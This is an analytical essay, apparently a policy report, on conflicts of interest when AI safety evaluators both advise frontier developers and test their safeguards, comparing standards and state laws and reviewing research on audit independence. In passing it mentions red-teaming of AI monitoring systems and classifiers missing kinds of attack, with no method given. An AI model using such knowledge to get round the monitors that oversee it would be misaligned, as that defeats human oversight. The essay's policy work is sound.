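Defenders of advisory work say that developers give more access to people they know and trust. But METR got the closest access in the table without charging for its risk assessments, and despite criticizing Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk.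 Five months later, Anthropic gave METR desks and company laptops.

Apollo has worked more closely with OpenAI than METR has with Anthropic, and has helped to build training environments there, yet its access is narrower. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can see only information relevant to agreed claims, models and periods, and can talk only to employees whom OpenAI selects. The two developers have different worries about secrecy, so the comparison proves little, but it is some evidence against the idea that testers must do advisory work to get access.

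The defenders can fairly reply that Anthropic already knew METR. A METR researcher had spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* acknowledges that Anthropic had shared some of the unpublished evidence "as part of other collaborations." Earlier joint work did build trust. But attacking a monitor is testing, and developers can get to know evaluators that way without hiring them to design anything.

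### When everyone learns from the same adviser

An evaluator that advises several developers can spread its mistakes along with its knowledge. Suppose four developers each write their own list of threats, and each has a 20% chance of overlooking a particular kind of attack. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all four overlook it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If all four instead adopt the list of an expert evaluator that has a 10% chance of overlooking it, each developer is less likely to overlook the attack, but the chance that all four do rises to 10%.

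Defenders can answer that halving each developer's risk is worthwhile, and that researchers who read the same papers share many assumptions anyway. Both points are good reasons to let evaluators advise. They also make it more important that someone else does the testing, because an attack the adviser overlooked would get past all four safeguards and the adviser's own tests.

### Other ways to pay the experts

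Advisory income could help evaluators keep experts who are hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum says that people who can both draw out a model's full abilities and understand a specialist field "remain scarce," and that outside assessment can't grow to the necessary scale without clear economic models. Tests tend to come in bursts before a release, so an evaluator that sells nothing else may struggle to keep a biologist on staff between bursts. Advisory work could pay her salary in the quiet months. If a rule took that income away, she might join a developer, and outside evaluators would lose her expertise.

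A common fund could replace some of this income. Under Tech Policy Press' plan, developers would pay in a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%. That would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million for each top company when the plan appeared in 2025. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the evaluators and rotate those that work with a single company. Steady payments from the fund could cover evaluators' costs in the months between tests, which fees for individual tests may not.

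Donors can also pay on this scale. In August 2026, METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than the plan would have collected from any one company. But METR is unusually well known, and less famous evaluators could not count on raising as much. The plan calls philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient. Developers could also stop contributing to a fund unless the law required them to pay. Until such a fund exists, a ban on advisory work would probably leave the field with fewer testers.

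Governments could pay for some of the advice instead. The AI Security Institute has published principles for evaluating safeguards, with a five-step process that any developer can follow without hiring a consultant. Published guidance can't replace an expert who knows a particular system, but outsiders with no stake in it can point out what it leaves out.

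## What AI standards and laws require

Most rules for AI evaluation so far are about money. They bar developers from paying more for a good result, and some also bar them from hiring an evaluator in which they have a financial interest. Only New York City's rules on software used in hiring and a California law that takes full effect in 2029 plainly forbid evaluators from judging their own work.

### Standards that evaluators have proposed

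AEF-1, the standard that some of AVERI's staff helped write, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer, and rules out pay that depends on the results. It also lets evaluators choose their own methods, so that they don't merely confirm an approach the developer has already picked.

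A duty to disclose would make the evaluator that tuned the classifier in March reveal that contract when it published the June test, but it wouldn't stop the test. Disclosure would still improve on current practice. Developers and evaluators mostly negotiate each contract individually and keep it confidential, and the public sometimes doesn't learn who the evaluator was. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing before release, and the Forum recommends standard terms for such agreements. Brundage and colleagues think standard terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient evaluator.

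Their own proposals, published in January 2026, go beyond disclosure. They call for "strict boundaries between assurance work and non-assurance work," such as consulting, and for restrictions on non-audit services. But they don't list the restricted services or explain what a boundary consists of. If a firewall between staff is enough, colleagues of the March team could test the classifier in June. But the proposals cite American audit rules as a precedent, and those rules ban certain services however a firm divides its staff. If that is the model, no one at the evaluator could run the June test.

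The difference would matter to some of the authors' employers. Two of the authors work at Apollo, which could go on both advising and testing OpenAI under a firewall but not under a ban. (The paper notes that its listed authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.)

Brundage and colleagues also want stricter independence for audits that are supposed to provide more confidence. They describe four levels:

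- At level 1, the auditor spends a few weeks on one system and relies heavily on what the developer says. It makes standard disclosures about conflicts of interest.
- At level 2, accredited auditors spend months gathering direct evidence. They need income from several sources, disclosed terms of engagement and cooling-off periods.
- At level 3, several auditors work with the developer for years, and somebody other than the developer pays them.
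- At level 4, several teams check the developer with "no shared dependencies," probably with government involvement.

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It estimates that a level 1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels are not yet feasible.

A short test like the one in June would be level 1. Raising it to level 2 or 3 would address much of the economic dependence but do little about the two kinds of attack missing from the March list. The cooling-off periods apply to people who move between an auditor and a developer, and nobody in the example changed jobs. Level 4 comes closer to addressing self-review, because testers who inherit the March list share a dependency with the people who wrote it, assuming a shared dependency can be a document as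 well as a technical system. However, nobody can carry out a level 4 audit yet.

Because experts are scarce, the paper allows exceptions to its rules if auditors justify and prominently disclose them. For example, if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a developer's recent employees could work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task while someone else led it. The staff who tuned the classifier could have a similar role in the June test, explaining how the classifier works to another evaluator who leads the test. The paper acknowledges that a lead auditor might be only a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. It suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which it says has improved results in financial auditing.

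### A revenue threshold that rewards other business

The proposals also create an incentive against separation. To limit economic dependence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid relying on any single client for a material share of revenue. Other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. In a footnote, Brundage and colleagues say that such limits may be hard to meet in a field with so few clients, but that it could be easier for a firm that also serves companies outside frontier AI or carries out "other non-auditing activities."

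Suppose four developers each pay an evaluator $1m a year for testing, and it has no other income. Each developer then provides 25% of its revenue. To reduce each share to 15%, the evaluator needs about $2.67m a year from other sources, for a total of about $6.67m. To reach 10%, it needs $6m from other sources, which is more than the $4m it earns from testing.

Selling advice to the same four developers wouldn't help, because if they all bought the same amount, each would still provide 25% of the revenue. The extra money has to come from other customers, so a revenue threshold is compatible with a client-level ban. A firm-level ban would make the threshold harder to meet, because the evaluator couldn't earn that money by advising smaller AI companies. It could still test those companies' models if they wanted to pay for tests.

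A revenue threshold could even reward a conflict of interest. When Apollo sells Watcher to companies that aren't frontier developers, each developer's share of Apollo's revenue falls, and Apollo becomes less dependent on any of them. But selling Watcher also gives Apollo a conflict of interest when it tests rival monitors. The paper leaves the figure open and suggests that AI may need a higher threshold than other fields. That seems sensible, because a low one would push small evaluators into selling products.

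### New York City's rules on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 doesn't concern frontier models, but it deals with self-review more directly. It forbids employers to screen job applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Under the city's rules, an auditor isn't independent if it is or ever was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. An auditor also isn't independent if, at any point during the audit, it has an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor, or a significant financial interest in either.

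The exclusion for developing the tool has no time limit, while the exclusions for employment and financial ties apply only during the audit. The law doesn't cover misuse classifiers, but if the same wording applied to them, the people who wrote the examples and set the threshold in March could not test the classifier in June. It is less clear whether their colleagues could, because the rules describe an auditor as a person or group, and an evaluator might argue that its testers are a separate group from its advisers.

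New York's rule is also easy to follow because many statisticians can do a bias audit, which mainly compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Few people can test a classifier for biological weapons, so excluding everyone who helped build one would make it harder to find a qualified tester.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The annual audits begin a year after that date or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations.

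California and New York also have frontier AI laws, but these only require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards. Another law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, distinguishes this description, a policy the developer writes for itself, from a duty to be audited.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a developer to retain an auditor if either one "has a financial interest in the other party." The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the results. The audit report must describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, along with "any conflicts of interest of any personnel involved in the audit." The provisions on audits don't mention advisory work.

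Whether the Act's rules restrict consulting depends on the meaning of "financial interest," which the Act doesn't define. In accounting, the term normally means shares, loans and similar holdings, not consulting contracts. Under that definition, an evaluator could tune a developer's classifier in March and audit the developer in June. A court might read the term more broadly and decide that an evaluator hoping for more consulting fees has a financial interest in the developer. The resulting ban would be odd, because it would cover a paid course on writing incident reports, which poses little danger to an audit, but not tuning a classifier for free.

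The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." This could include a rule against self-review, since accountants already have one. But the Act doesn't name any standards, and an evaluator that isn't an accounting firm could reasonably argue that its field has none that are generally accepted. The duty to report conflicts covers the people who work on the audit, so if the March advisers didn't work on it, the report might not mention their contract.

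Even a strict rule on auditors would not directly cover the June test. The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has published a safety framework, followed it and set up adequate internal controls. The framework must separately describe how the developer uses third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations," which would include a test of a classifier. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarize the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. It doesn't have to state whether those evaluators also gave it advice, and the Act doesn't require them to be independent.

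The auditor might still rely on the June result. If the developer promised in its framework to use a classifier that blocks most misuse attempts, the auditor has to decide whether the developer kept that promise, and a published catch rate of 95% would look like good evidence. An auditor with no ties to the developer could then unknowingly repeat the March team's mistake.

### California's ban on auditing your own work

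California's AB 1405, which became law on September 9, 2026, bars state-registered auditors from conducting audits that require them to evaluate their own work. That work includes any system, process, control or assessment that the auditor "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated for the auditee." CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the text of the law.

The classifier is such a system, and choosing its threshold and writing its examples would be material work by almost any standard. Using different staff in June wouldn't solve the problem, because the law defines an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, and the same corporation would be doing both jobs. The ban applies whether or not the developer paid for the advice. It has no fixed waiting period and lasts as long as the audit would require the evaluator to judge something it made.

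The law allows evaluators to do much other advisory work. An evaluator that taught a developer's staff to write clearer incident reports could still audit the developer's classifiers. However, a more general clause might prevent the audit if the evaluator had a business relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. A very large training contract could count as such a relationship, but a reasonable fee for the audit doesn't by itself.

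Where appropriate, the audit report must also describe measures that the auditor believes would reasonably address each deficiency. The law therefore treats recommendations as a normal part of an audit, much as IESBA does. But an auditor that carries out its own recommendation, for example by writing new training examples, has probably designed part of the control and can't audit it.

The law applies less clearly to some arrangements. If an evaluator audited a developer that had copied a classifier the evaluator designed for another developer, it would not have designed the classifier "for the auditee." A product sold to many customers raises the same question. If OpenAI bought Watcher and hired Apollo to audit OpenAI's monitoring, Apollo could say it built Watcher for the whole market. But it would still be evaluating its own work, and the law's examples of such work aren't exhaustive, so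 the state could reasonably refuse to accept the audit.

According to CalMatters, licensed accountants automatically satisfy the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, including the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Whether a Big Four firm could audit a classifier it had tuned would therefore depend on the accountants' code. California's accountancy board, not the agency that registers AI auditors, would investigate any complaint.

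The bigger limit is that the law covers only audits of controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with California law. A developer's published safety framework is a legal requirement there, so an audit of whether the classifier works as the developer promised in the framework would probably count. A test that a developer commissions for a system card probably wouldn't, even if the testers did the same things. An evaluator with a conflict of interest could avoid the ban by calling its work a test instead of an audit.

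The state has until January 1, 2029, to open its register, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Anyone will be able to report misconduct to the Government Operations Agency, which can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years and may not punish employees who report violations. These provisions matter because employees may know who designed a safeguard, which outsiders rarely do. The agency can also adopt further professional standards, so it could add a list of prohibited services without a new law.

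The final law is weaker on job changes than earlier drafts, which would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars the people doing the audit from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. A 12-month wait remains for people moving from a developer to an auditor if they had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit.

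### California's voluntary verifiers

The governor signed SB 813 on the same day. It sets up a system for recognizing "independent verification organizations," auditors the state has judged expert at assessing AI risks. According to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, the system is voluntary and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Government Operations Agency then has a year to publish the criteria for recognition.

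According to the bill text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking website, the agency must consider whether an applicant is good at "managing potential conflicts of interest." Applicants can charge developers market rates but can't accept pay that depends on the results. They must also have "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed." The bill doesn't mention advisory work. An evaluator that tuned a developer's classifier doesn't depend on the developer for its management or operations, so it could meet that condition and still review its own work.

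The agency could close this gap in its criteria. GovBuddy's text directs it to consider existing standards from auditing bodies and to match them where practicable, so it would have good reason to copy IESBA's rule on self-review. It must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers may prefer a looser rule because their employers buy the advice.

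From 2029, a recognized organization that conducts covered audits will also have to register under AB 1405 and obey its ban. But SB 813 doesn't require recognized organizations to conduct compliance audits. The state could therefore recognize an organization as independent if it only tested models and safeguards, and the ban wouldn't apply to it.

Recognition has some legal value because, if someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, an audit done to the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which records changes to the bill, shows that an early version would have protected developers much more. Courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a private organization had certified its model, unless the person suing could prove otherwise. A lenient certifier could then have made it harder for injured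 people to win. Without that presumption, a mistaken audit does less damage in court, and the lack of a clear rule on advice matters less.

### The classifier under each rule

The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so any limit on that auditor's other work would depend on the companies. In the European Union, a code of practice under the AI Act sets out when developers of the riskiest general-purpose models need independent outside evaluators. Developers don't have to sign the code, but following it is one way to show that they comply with the Act.

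The table shows how the other rules would apply to the evaluator that tuned the classifier in March and wants to test it in June, if they all covered that test. Local Law 144 actually applies only to hiring tools, and the Illinois law and AB 1405 apply only to compliance audits.

| Rule | Status | Treatment of advisory work | Could the evaluator test the classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as described by Brundage and colleagues | Voluntary standard | Disclosure | Probably, if it disclosed the March contract |
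| Proposals by Brundage and colleagues | Published January 2026 | Separation, through "strict boundaries" | With different staff if a boundary means a firewall; otherwise no |
| New York City, Local Law 144 rules | Enforced since July 2023 | Ban on auditors who helped develop the tool | Not the March staff; unclear for their colleagues |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Not mentioned; bans financial interests and requires a report of staff conflicts | Yes, unless the advisory contract counts as a financial interest |
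| California, AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 | Ban on auditing your own work | No, even with different staff; accounting firms follow their own code |
| California, SB 813 | In force January 1, 2027; criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Not mentioned; requires management of conflicts | Depends on the criteria |

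## Do advisory fees from a client make its audits worse?

People who disagree about AI evaluators partly disagree about the factual question of whether an organization checks a client less well when that client also pays it for advice. Supporters of a ban expect worse checking. Those who would let testers advise expect better checking, because advisers learn how the client works. Supporters of firewalls think the effect depends on the advice. Researchers have examined the records of thousands of audited companies, and the results don't fully support any of these positions.

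Researchers can study whether advisory fees affect audits because many countries make companies publish what they pay their auditors. *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) reviewed 124 studies that compare these fees with some measure of audit quality. Australia has required disclosure since 1971 and Britain since 1991, but only five of the studies appeared before 2000. Most came after February 2001, when the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, began requiring public companies to disclose the fees they pay their auditors.

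### Measuring advice and audit quality

The usual measure of advisory work is the fee ratio, a client's non-audit fees divided by everything it pays its auditor. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor $27 million for non-audit work and $25 million for the audit, a ratio of 0.52, which was ordinary at the time. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* describes 3,074 American companies that published their fees in early 2001. More than 95% bought non-audit services from their auditor, and these services made up roughly half of the average company's bill.

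The ratio doesn't reflect the size of the fees. A client that pays $30,000 for its audit and $30,000 for advice has a ratio of 0.5, but no large audit firm would risk its reputation to keep that client. Some researchers therefore use total fees, or how much more a company pays than similar companies do.

Audit quality is harder to measure, because outsiders rarely see how an auditor reached a decision. Researchers use stand-ins:

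- Discretionary accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash its operations bring in. A statistical model predicts how large they should be, and the rest counts as discretionary. If a company reports $10 million in profit and $7 million in cash, its accruals are $3 million. If the model predicts $2 million, the discretionary part is $1 million. A large figure may mean that managers manipulated profits and the auditor let them.
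- Narrowly met forecasts. Managers who adjust their figures often aim to match what stock analysts predicted, or to beat it by a cent a share.
- Restatements. These are corrections to accounts that a company has already published, which means the auditor approved figures that were wrong.
- Going-concern opinions. These are warnings from the auditor that the company may not survive. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to leave the warning out.

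Researchers then estimate an equation like this one:

quality problem = a + b × fee ratio + c × other features of the company + error

The other features include size, growth and recent losses. b measures how much the problem grows as the fee ratio rises, among companies that are alike in those features. Suppose the problem is discretionary accruals, measured as a percentage of the company's assets, and b is 2. A company with a ratio of 0.75 would have discretionary accruals one percentage point higher than a similar company with a ratio of 0.25. For yes-or-no outcomes such as restatements, researchers use a version of the equation that estimates a probability.

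A positive b is a sign of harm only if the equation includes every other reason companies that buy a lot of advice might have unusual accounts. Much of the later debate has been about whether the equation leaves any out.

### Harm in the first American data

In 2002, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson published an early study of the new American disclosures, covering the 3,074 non-financial companies above. They found that companies that paid high non-audit fees were less likely to fall just short of analysts' forecasts and more likely to match them or beat them by a cent. Nelson told MIT Sloan Management Review that moving a typical company from the quarter of the sample with the lowest fee ratios to the quarter with the highest would raise its chance of matching or narrowly beating forecasts by 8%. Companies that paid higher non-audit fees also had larger discretionary accruals.

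A third test found no link between fees and small increases in profit over the previous year, another suspicious pattern. Nelson explained that investors at the time cared mostly about forecasts, so managers had little reason to aim for the previous year's profit. She may be right, but she offered this explanation after seeing the result. She also said the study couldn't rule out benefits from the auditor's extra knowledge and suggested only that the harm was larger on average.

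According to Habib's *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* (2012), the drafters of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act relied on the study. But the link it found was weak. Habib converts its result for accruals into a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The fee ratio therefore accounted for about a quarter of one percent (0.05 squared) of the variation in discretionary accruals between companies.

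Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew repeated the test in 2003 with 3,069 observations, each covering one company in one year. They adjusted the accruals for company performance, because companies that do unusually well or badly tend to have unusual accruals even without manipulating their accounts. A higher fee ratio still went with larger accruals when they measured only size, regardless of whether the accruals raised or lowered profit. They found no link between the fee ratio and accruals that increased profit, or between the fee ratio and meeting analysts' forecasts.

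The second way of counting better fits the worry about lenient auditors, since clients mostly want to look more profitable than they are. Managers sometimes understate profit, for example to save some for a bad year, so a lenient auditor could allow accruals in both directions. But if the accruals that raise reported profit show no effect by themselves, the case against advisory fees is much weaker.

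Larcker and Richardson (2004), in *Fees Paid to Audit Firms, Accrual Choices and Corporate Governance*, again found in 5,103 observations that a higher fee ratio went with larger accruals. They then statistically sorted companies into clusters and estimated the relationship separately for each, and the pattern appeared in only about 8.5% of the sample. When they used the amount of fees instead of the ratio, companies that paid their auditors more had smaller accruals.

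Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where the two worked, presented this as a challenge to the idea that consulting contracts routinely make auditors ignore problems. That seems a fair reading if the emphasis is on "routinely." A problem in one company out of twelve could still badly hurt investors, and it would mostly be hidden in an average over the whole sample. But a method that searches for clusters with different patterns may find some by chance, so other researchers would have to find the same cluster in new data before anyone based a rule on it.

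### Warnings and corrections

Managers choose accruals, and auditors may or may not challenge them, but the auditor alone decides whether to issue a going-concern opinion, a warning that the company may not stay in business. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined these opinions in a sample of 1,158 financially distressed American companies. Auditors that earned more from non-audit services were no less likely to issue the warning. The paper also found no link between the opinions and audit fees or total fees. The result held when it used fees above the expected level and when it allowed for the possibility that opinions and fees influence each other.

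In *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*, Geiger and Rama (2003) studied the same kind of decision because it takes so much judgment, which gives an auditor room to accept the client's view. Quick and colleagues report that this study also found no effect of non-audit fees.

*Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that had restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that had not. It used data on the fees for each type of service, which few other studies had. It found no clear link between restatements and fees for designing financial information systems or for internal audit, two services that Congress had just banned auditors from selling to their audit clients. Restatements were less common among companies that bought more tax services from their auditor, and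 more common among those that bought more services of unspecified kinds.

This counts against the American ban because it points to harm from services that aren't on the ban's list, but it isn't conclusive. The unspecified services are a leftover category, so it is hard to say what work the auditors did or why it was associated with errors. Restatements are also rare, and some wrong accounts are never corrected.

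### Averages over many studies

Studies had found mixed results, so Habib combined 42 of them, with 89,209 observations in total. He converted each result into a correlation, counted it as positive if it suggested that non-audit fees do harm, and gave larger studies more weight. In the draft of his paper, the average correlation is 0.02, with a range of 0.014 to 0.026. That is very small, but chance alone would hardly ever produce it in a sample this large.

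The average combines quite different indirect measures of audit quality. Some studies measure conservatism, meaning how much more quickly a company reports bad news than good. Others measure how people outside the company, such as investors and lenders, react.

| Stand-in | Studies | Average correlation (positive means harm) | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary accruals | 14 | 0.010 | No |
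| Audit opinions, and shareholders' votes on the auditor | 14 | 0.033 | Yes |
| Conservatism | 3 | −0.027 | Yes, in favor of advice |
| Restatements | 3 | −0.030 | No |
| Reactions of investors, lenders and analysts | 8 | 0.034 | Yes |

Eleven of the 42 studies (the eight in the last row and three on shareholders' votes) are about what outsiders think of the auditor. Outside confidence matters, but it doesn't show whether the audits were worse. Habib doesn't give an average for the other 31 studies, but calculated from his figures with his weights, it is 0.007, which is within the range that chance could produce.

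Even an average of 0.007 may be too high. Habib counts a 2006 British study by Rick Antle and colleagues as a finding of harm, while Quick and colleagues list it as evidence that advice improved the accounts. If Quick and colleagues are right, the study's sign should be reversed, which lowers the average for the 31 studies to 0.003. The average is a poor basis for a rule in either direction because it depends so much on the reading of one paper.

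Even a tiny correlation can matter, however. Suppose that auditors miss a serious error in 2% of audits, and that half of all clients buy a lot of advice. A correlation of 0.02 would then mean a failure rate of about 2.3% among the clients that buy a lot of advice and 1.7% among the rest. The first group would have a third more failures, which most investors would want to know about. Restatements are the stand-in closest to this example. On average, they are slightly less common among clients that buy more advice, but that average rests on only three studies.

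Such small effects also explain some of the disagreement. If the true correlation were 0.02, a study would need about 19,600 observations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The largest of Habib's 42 studies had 16,243, and most had far fewer. Researchers studying the same small effect would therefore often find nothing, and a few would find an effect in the wrong direction.

The studies' results differ by more than chance alone can explain. Habib's measure of disagreement between them was 220, and a value above about 75 would be very unlikely if they were all estimating the same effect. Sorting the studies by stand-in explained only 14% of the disagreement. The disagreement also means that the range of 0.014 to 0.026 is too narrow, because his method of calculating it assumes one true effect.

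The newer review by Quick and colleagues lists each study's findings instead of calculating an average, and the list shows how much the results depend on the stand-in used for audit quality. Of 19 studies of going-concern opinions, ten found no effect, four found harm, and five had results that varied with factors such as the type of service or the auditor's expertise. Of 14 studies of qualified opinions, in which the auditor expresses reservations about the accounts, six found harm, six found essentially none, one found an improvement and one had mixed results. Most of the British studies found lower audit quality at clients that bought more advice, but most of those from the United States, Australia and New Zealand did not.

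Counting studies like this gives a study of 76 companies as much weight as one of 5,000, and "no significant effect" in a small sample mostly means that the researchers couldn't tell whether there was one. Quick and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't justify restricting advisory work to improve the audits themselves, though it may justify doing so to reassure the public. Jere Francis had reached a similar view in *Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services?* (2006), where he wrote that 40 years of research had produced no "smoking gun" connecting these services with failed audits.

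### Tax advice and what auditors learn from it

If auditors learn something useful by advising a client, tax work is a likely place to see it. Tax advisers go through a company's contracts, losses and foreign subsidiaries every year, and they may hear about money trouble before the auditors do. Two studies are consistent with this. In the study by Kinney and colleagues, companies that bought more tax services from their auditor had fewer restatements. Dahlia Robinson (2008) studied 209 American companies that filed for bankruptcy and found that the more tax work an auditor had done, the more likely it was to have warned that the company might fail.

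Quick and colleagues list several studies from the United States, Germany and South Korea in which companies that bought tax services from their auditor had better accounts. American companies that did so were less likely to report a serious weakness in their internal controls. Lisa De Simone and colleagues (2015) concluded that these companies had fixed their controls in time and had less to report, rather than that their auditors had kept quiet.

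The evidence is less favorable for the tax figures themselves. Every company has to estimate the tax it will owe, and if the auditor's colleagues advised on the tax plan, the auditor is checking an estimate that depends on their advice. Two recent American studies, Carr and colleagues (2021) and Choudhary and colleagues (2022), found that these estimates were less accurate at companies that bought tax services from their auditor. An earlier study, by Cristi Gleason and Lillian Mills (2011), found that such companies set aside more adequate amounts for tax disputes. Ling Lei Lisic (2014) found that companies that bought tax services from their auditor manipulated their tax expense less if their audit committee was effective, and more if it was weak.

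It may also matter whether the service is repeated. An adviser who returns every year learns more about the client than one hired for a single project, and can use that knowledge in the next audit. Jeffrey Paterson and Adrian Valencia (2011) found fewer restatements at companies that bought tax services regularly, but not at those that bought them once. They found more restatements at companies that bought other kinds of advice, whether regularly or once. Findings from Malaysia conflict, with one study linking recurring services to fewer restatements and another linking recurring tax services to lower-quality accruals.

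Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors that earned more from other services issued fewer going-concern opinions, as critics feared, but also made fewer errors, counting both missed failures and false alarms. For example, if ten of 100 distressed companies will fail, an auditor who warns about 30, including eight of the ten, makes 22 false alarms and misses two failures, for 24 errors. An auditor who knows the companies better might warn about only 20, again including eight that fail, and so make 12 false alarms and miss two failures, for 14 errors.

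But suppose the second auditor warns about only 18 companies, six of which fail. That makes 12 false alarms and four missed failures, or 16 errors, which is still well below 24 even though the auditor has missed twice as many failures. Fewer false alarms don't help investors who lose money in the two extra companies it missed, so a lower number of errors isn't enough to show that advising improved the audits.

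### Why the findings conflict

Companies that are growing fast, taking over rivals or moving abroad need consultants, and their accounts are also hard to predict. Suppose half of all companies are taking over others and have a fee ratio of 0.6 and discretionary accruals of 8% of assets, while the rest have a ratio of 0.3 and accruals of 4%. Even if auditors are equally strict with everyone, researchers who don't know about the takeovers will find that companies with higher fee ratios have larger accruals. Something like this may have happened in the early American data. When J. Kenneth Reynolds, Donald Deis and Jere Francis (2004) accounted for how fast each company's assets were growing, the fee ratio no longer had any effect in their sample of 2,507 companies.

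Other differences between companies can also make advice look harmful when it isn't. A struggling company may hire its auditor's consultants and recover with their help, which gives the auditor an honest reason not to issue a warning. Kinney and colleagues note that some companies refuse to buy anything except the audit from their auditor. These may be careful companies that probably keep careful accounts too, which makes the companies that buy advice look worse by comparison.

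Researchers often respond by predicting each company's fees from its size and other features and then studying only the part that the prediction doesn't explain. Amir, Guan and Livne (2019) did this in *Abnormal Fees and Timely Loss Recognition* for 2001 to 2007 and 2010 to 2015. According to Quick and colleagues, they found that fees had no effect on how quickly companies reported losses. This method is better than using the raw ratio, but the unexplained part of the fee may still reflect a takeover or a crisis that the researchers couldn't see.

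Weak measures of audit quality add to the confusion. Researchers use several competing models of normal accruals, none clearly better than the others, and each can misclassify a complicated business as dishonest. Meeting a forecast or receiving a clean audit opinion doesn't show that the audit was bad, since many companies meet forecasts because business went well, and a clean opinion is correct if the accounts are. In one survey, auditors and investors considered restatements the best public sign of a bad audit, but restatements are too rare for most samples. A more promising approach is to study one item in the accounts that depends heavily on judgment. *Do Non-Audit Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (Shipman, 2014) uses goodwill, which is what a company paid for a business beyond the value of its separate assets. The company is supposed to write goodwill down when the purchase turns out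 badly, but managers often don't want to. A later study of goodwill by Joseph Carcello and colleagues (2020) found harm from non-audit fees.

A finding of no effect can also result from two effects that cancel out. Audit quality depends on both finding errors and being willing to report them. Suppose an auditor who gives no advice finds 60% of serious errors and reports 90% of those, or 54% of the total. Advising the client might raise the share it finds to 72% but lower the share it reports to 75%, which is also 54% of the total. Researchers would see no difference, even though the advising auditor withholds a quarter of the errors it finds. If it could keep the knowledge it gains from advising and still report 90% of what it finds, it would reveal about 65% of serious errors. Someone who favors firewalls could therefore accept the finding of no effect and still want reform.

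To separate the effect of fees from the effect of what an auditor learns by advising a client, some researchers look at advice that the client buys later. An auditor can't learn anything from a project that hasn't started, but may already be hoping for the contract. Monika Causholli and colleagues (2014) found that, before the American ban of 2002, clients that went on to buy more non-audit services showed more signs of manipulated profits. They found no such link after the ban. In Spain, David Castillo-Merino and colleagues (2020) found worse accounts at companies that later bought consulting, but not at those that later bought tax or audit-related services. This is some of the better evidence that the hope of future fees can affect an audit. But companies about to buy a lot of consulting may already be in some upheaval, which could also explain their worse accounts, so the method doesn't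 completely isolate the effect of future fees.

Many of the newer studies are limited because they cover years after the law had banned many of the services that worried people most. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* (Read, 2015) examined 203 American companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013 and found no significant link between non-audit fees and going-concern opinions. This result suggests that the services still allowed did little harm. It doesn't show whether the banned services would have been harmless too, and citing studies like this against the ban assumes that they would have been.

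Finally, Quick and colleagues point out that editors prefer significant findings, so published studies may exaggerate any effect. But this field may also have had the opposite bias. Francis, whom Habib quotes, thought that the study by Frankel and colleagues had upset the accounting establishment and that some academics sympathized with it. That would explain why leading journals, which rarely publish papers that find no effect, published so many of them.

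### Fees measure dependence better than self-review

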